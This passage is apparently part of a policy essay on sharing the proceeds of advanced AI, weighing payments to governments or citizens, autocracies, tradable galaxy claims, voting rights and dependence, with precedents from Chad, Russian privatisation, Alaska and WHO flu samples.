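Sponsors could instead pay the government and restrict how it spends the money. The World Bank tried this when it helped finance an oil pipeline from Chad, whose president, Idriss Déby, had seized power in 1990. A 1999 law reserved 10% of the state's direct oil revenue for future generations and most of the rest for purposes such as health and education. Soon after the oil began to flow, Chad abolished the fund for future generations and allowed spending on security. The Bank suspended its loans and then accepted a compromise, but it had little leverage left because the pipeline was already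 built, and it withdrew in 2008.

Any design must also attract the rulers who sign the agreement. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* points out that Plan A would make ordinary Chinese people much richer but leave their leaders with less power, at home and abroad. The reply was that those leaders would otherwise lose the race to the United States, and could lose power or even their lives. That may be true of China's leaders, but a dictator whose country isn't in the race faces no such danger and would probably refuse a deal that paid only the citizens. Combining a modest payment to each government with direct payments to citizens might satisfy both, with the citizens' portion increasing as the pool grows.

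### An autocrat's share of the future

Some readers of Plan A fear that a permanent national share would make dictatorship permanent. If China received a fraction of the reachable galaxies, its ruler might have power over everyone who ever lived in them, perhaps 10<sup>52</sup> people by one speculative estimate. A fraction a thousand times smaller would still hold 10<sup>49</sup> people. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died or the army stopped obeying, and advanced AI might prevent both.

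The objection applies fully to territory but less to income. A grant of galaxies gives a ruler places where nobody else can intervene, whereas a yearly dividend gives the ruler money that the payers can stop or that can end on a set date.

One reply is to attach conditions about rights. Commenters on *AI 2040* note that the scenario forbids slavery and torture and could add a right to leave. Others doubt that this is enough, because torture is hard to define and brainwashing even harder. A believer could also tell an AI system to keep him faithful forever, and others might copy him to prove their own loyalty. A defender of the scenario answers that agreeing to mutual tolerance ended many religious wars, and that the alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values win.

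Someone would have to enforce the conditions. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers how to do this across distances at which news of a crime could take millions of years to arrive. Under its proposal, every spacecraft leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI able to overpower the colonists and stop them from seizing others' property, endangering the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. A bad rule could last indefinitely, and a flaw shared by all the AIs could affect every colony. The paper is probably against the proposal unless there are strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only those few rules. The AI would also leave a moderately cruel dictatorship alone, since colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked.

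If people kept their payments when they moved abroad, rulers would have some reason to treat them better. If each person received $25,000 a year, a dictator whose rule drove out a million people would lose the chance to tax $25 billion a year. He might close the border instead, so the agreement would have to make freedom to leave a condition of the government's own share.

Excluding all autocracies would leave most of the world's population out of the agreement. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, classified countries with 72% of the world's population as autocracies in 2024, including India. China would also have a strong reason to race to develop AI if it could expect nothing from an agreement.

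Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, because AI will soon make it possible to repress people on an unprecedented scale. That is a reason not to give China half of everything, but it doesn't rule out a smaller share. In Forethought's model of a race, a China with a 10% chance of winning would accept anything above 2.5 of the 10,000 units at stake. If the United States offered 500, China would be certain to control 5% of the future, whereas a race would give it a 10% chance of controlling all of it. Even someone who cared only about limiting the Chinese government's control of the future should prefer the deal, because it cuts the expected share from 10% to 5%. With even odds and an equal split, the expected share would be the same with or without a deal. The comparison assumes that China keeps the deal and doesn't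 use its 5% to take more. It also assumes that an American victory would be a victory for freedom, although MacAskill worries that a country with sole control of superintelligence could itself become a dictatorship.

### Whether holders could sell

In Plan A's epilogue, people receive claims to distant galaxies and can sell them. Plan A accepts that the rich could end up with most of space, because everyone would still be wealthy by today's standards. One critic argues that this would create a permanent underclass. The amount of usable energy a person owns might determine how long they can live, so someone with 1,000 galaxies might live 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The critic would ban selling, leasing or borrowing against the claims, much as American law stops pensioners from signing away their Social Security.

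Mass selling is possible because the price of claims would fall until buyers could afford them. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts this, saying there isn't enough money on Earth to buy more than a few people's claims. Roughly 20 billion galaxies' worth of matter is within reach, or 2.5 galaxies for each person alive. If everyone sold and buyers spent 1% of the world's assets, about $5 trillion, a galaxy would cost $250 and each person would get $625. Someone with $1 billion could buy four million galaxies. In practice, many people would hold out for more, and buyers would offer less if they expected a later government to cancel such lopsided sales.

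The case for allowing sales is clearest with an ordinary dividend. Suppose a claim pays $12.15 in the first year and the payment grows by 10% a year, for a total of about $2,000 over 30 years. A Kenyan farmer who can borrow only at 30% interest should value the claim at about $60 today, while an investor content with a 12% return should value it at about $254. If they agreed on $150, both would gain, and the farmer could buy tools or pay for an operation. A ban on selling would protect him from accepting too low a price, but it would also prevent this sale.

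The example also shows why claims would move from poor people to rich people even without cheating or mistakes. Those who most need cash would sell first, leaving their children no claim to inherit. Plan A's supplement on space considers a compromise of making people wait before they can sell, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic. Holders could also be allowed to sell a few years of income but not the claim itself.

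The critic compares tradable galaxies with Russia's privatisation vouchers. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who had worked on the voucher programme, described it in *Privatizing Russia* (1995). Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, and holders could sell it, exchange it for shares or put it into an investment fund. Voucher prices implied that all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, so people who sold their vouchers got very little.

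But the right to sell only partly explains why ownership became so concentrated. In most companies, managers and workers could buy a majority of the shares on special terms before outsiders could bid. Black, Kraakman and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, put much of the blame on managers and controlling shareholders who looted the companies while the law did little to stop them. Some of the largest fortunes came from the "loans for shares" auctions of 1995, which did not use vouchers and let well-connected bankers acquire stakes in oil and metal companies cheaply. If Russians had been forbidden to sell, they would often have kept shares in companies that others were looting. A ban on selling AI shares would therefore do little for their holders unless courts or auditors protected the shares' value.

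Alaska is a better precedent for shares that people cannot sell. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's indigenous peoples with about $963 million and 44 million acres, which went to corporations they owned. Shareholders could not sell their stock for 20 years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to end it. The ban kept the shares with indigenous families. Children born after the settlement received no shares unless they inherited them or the corporation's shareholders voted to issue more.

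When a government holds the claim, it can sell the income of people not yet born. In 2013 and 2014, for example, Chad's state oil company borrowed about $2 billion from the trading firm Glencore and promised to repay it with future oil. Oil prices then collapsed, and repayments took most of the money the government would otherwise have received. A ban on selling or pledging the claim is easier to justify for governments than for individuals, because the officials who spend the money are not the people who later go without it.

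Taxes could undo some of the concentration. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that voters who tolerate great fortunes today may be less tolerant if the owners are immortal and no longer work. If taxes kept the return on wealth below economic growth, large fortunes would shrink as a share of the economy. With a 3% after-tax return and 5% growth, a fortune's share would fall to about 15% of its original level in a century. Such taxes work best within one democratic country. If Kenyans had sold their claims to Americans, Kenyan voters could not tax the buyers.

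The critic also proposes leaving most of space unallocated. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, by whatever method seemed best at the time. If stars were evenly spread, the second shell would hold seven times as much as the first region, and the third nineteen times as much. A mistake in the first round would therefore affect only a small part of the total. A treaty on Earth could do something similar by letting people sell only the shares they had already received, so nobody could sell a lifetime's income in one bad year.

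### Income without a vote

Power sharing changes the balance of power between giver and recipient, while benefit sharing leaves it roughly as it was. Supervised use of a model that is two generations old is a benefit, as is an invitation to suggest safety tests. Giving a country a copy of the newest model's weights, or a veto over that model's release, transfers power. Money can be either a benefit or a transfer of power. A payment of $3 billion a year to Nigeria would not worry the US government, but an irrevocable $200 billion a year to China could pay for a great many chips and weapons.

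If China closed its frontier AI programme in exchange for a dividend, it might need power to make the United States keep paying. A country like Ethiopia would give up much less, so money alone might be enough.

In the project MacAskill describes in Forethought, countries that buy equity also get votes. If they bought all the equity open to them, they would have 23 votes, the United States 52 and the other founders 15. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what limits to place on its values, would need 60 of these 90 votes. The United States could get the 8 more it needed from either the other founders or the buyers, so it might sometimes have reason to court buyers such as India and Brazil. If two-thirds of the founders also had to agree, as MacAskill prefers, the buyers' votes would rarely matter.

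Countries that are merely in good standing probably get no vote. The draft treaty lists influence as a benefit of membership, although it also says votes follow equity. If their 10% share did carry votes, all the countries outside the founding group would together have 33 votes out of 100, just short of the number needed to block a major decision. Countries merely in good standing would also have no seats on the board, since those go to countries that have provided more than 1% of the investment.

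Other countries would have even less say in Plan A. Scott Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in Astral Codex Ten. They could help monitor the special zones where AI-driven growth takes place, but the United States and China would set the limit on AI abilities. Around 2040, the scenario's governments hand final control over matters such as nuclear weapons to AI systems they have come to trust. A country that had accepted a dividend instead of a vote would have little influence over that decision and could hardly reverse it.

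Those who control an AI system can also stop sharing what it produces. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the European think tank ECFR, describes access to AI as "fragile and reversible" because a few providers can withdraw it. It recommends jointly governed infrastructure, binding rights of access and clauses that guarantee continued service. A cash dividend is just as easy to stop. Votes would help other countries defend the dividend, but a leader strong enough to keep the money could also ignore the votes.

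Supporters of American control reply that the leading states would never join if many others could block them. MacAskill gives the United States a majority for this reason, and so that the project can act quickly. If each of 193 countries independently had a 99% chance of approving a proposal, all of them would approve it only 14% of the time. With nine countries, the figure is 91%. Real votes are not independent, but a single determined member can do great damage. The World Trade Organization appoints its appeal judges by consensus, and since 2019 it has had too few to hear appeals because the United States blocked new appointments.

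The danger of a veto depends on what it blocks. If a minority could block the release of a new model, a deadlock would waste time and money, but a deadlock over whether to pause training might be fatal. The rules could therefore require broad consent to speed up and much less to slow down, though a country that was behind would be tempted to use the lower threshold to catch up.

Company law offers a model for a narrower protection. In Britain, a company that wants to change the rights attached to one class of shares generally needs the consent of holders of three-quarters of that class. If MacAskill's project followed this rule, the founders could run it as they liked but could not cut the 10% reserve or change its conditions unless most of the countries that held it agreed. The United States would give up no control over AI development, so it should find this rule much easier to accept than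 a general veto. The rule would not help the holders if the United States broke the treaty.

### Sharing that deepens dependence

Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij, writing in Tech Policy Press in 2025, are more sceptical of the approach. They argue that what rich countries call sharing can reproduce dependence, and that calling the proceeds "benefits" hides that much of the value came from poorer countries. If the United States or China decides what to share and with whom, recipients must choose a patron, and both countries become more powerful. The people with the least influence over AI today could also have no say in how the world governs it.

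Wiaterek and Snoeij cite medicine as a warning, because poorer countries have provided genetic material for research but have often failed to get the resulting products. Indonesia, for example, learned that an Australian company had used one of its bird flu samples to develop a vaccine, and stopped sending samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) around the end of 2006. Scientists needed the samples to track the virus, which gave Indonesia bargaining power. A 2011 WHO agreement led manufacturers to sign contracts promising the organisation about 10% of their vaccines in a future flu pandemic. By withholding its samples, Indonesia obtained something close to an assured share for the world.

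Wiaterek and Snoeij want countries with similar bargaining power to demand more than a dividend. India, for example, could use its market to ask for the means to develop frontier systems at home as well as access to foreign ones. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn that AI could exclude billions of people from its benefits if it continues on its present course, and that no systematic arrangement exists to prevent this.

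These demands conflict with restraint. An agreement that limits frontier training cannot also help India develop frontier systems, unless India does so inside the agreed regime. The conflict is much smaller for a country such as Kenya, which mainly needs to keep its services running if a supplier withdraws. Kenya could spend a cash dividend on electricity, trained staff and enough permitted chips to run open models at home. A dividend paid in credits for an American company's models would make Kenya's hospitals depend on that company a little more each year.
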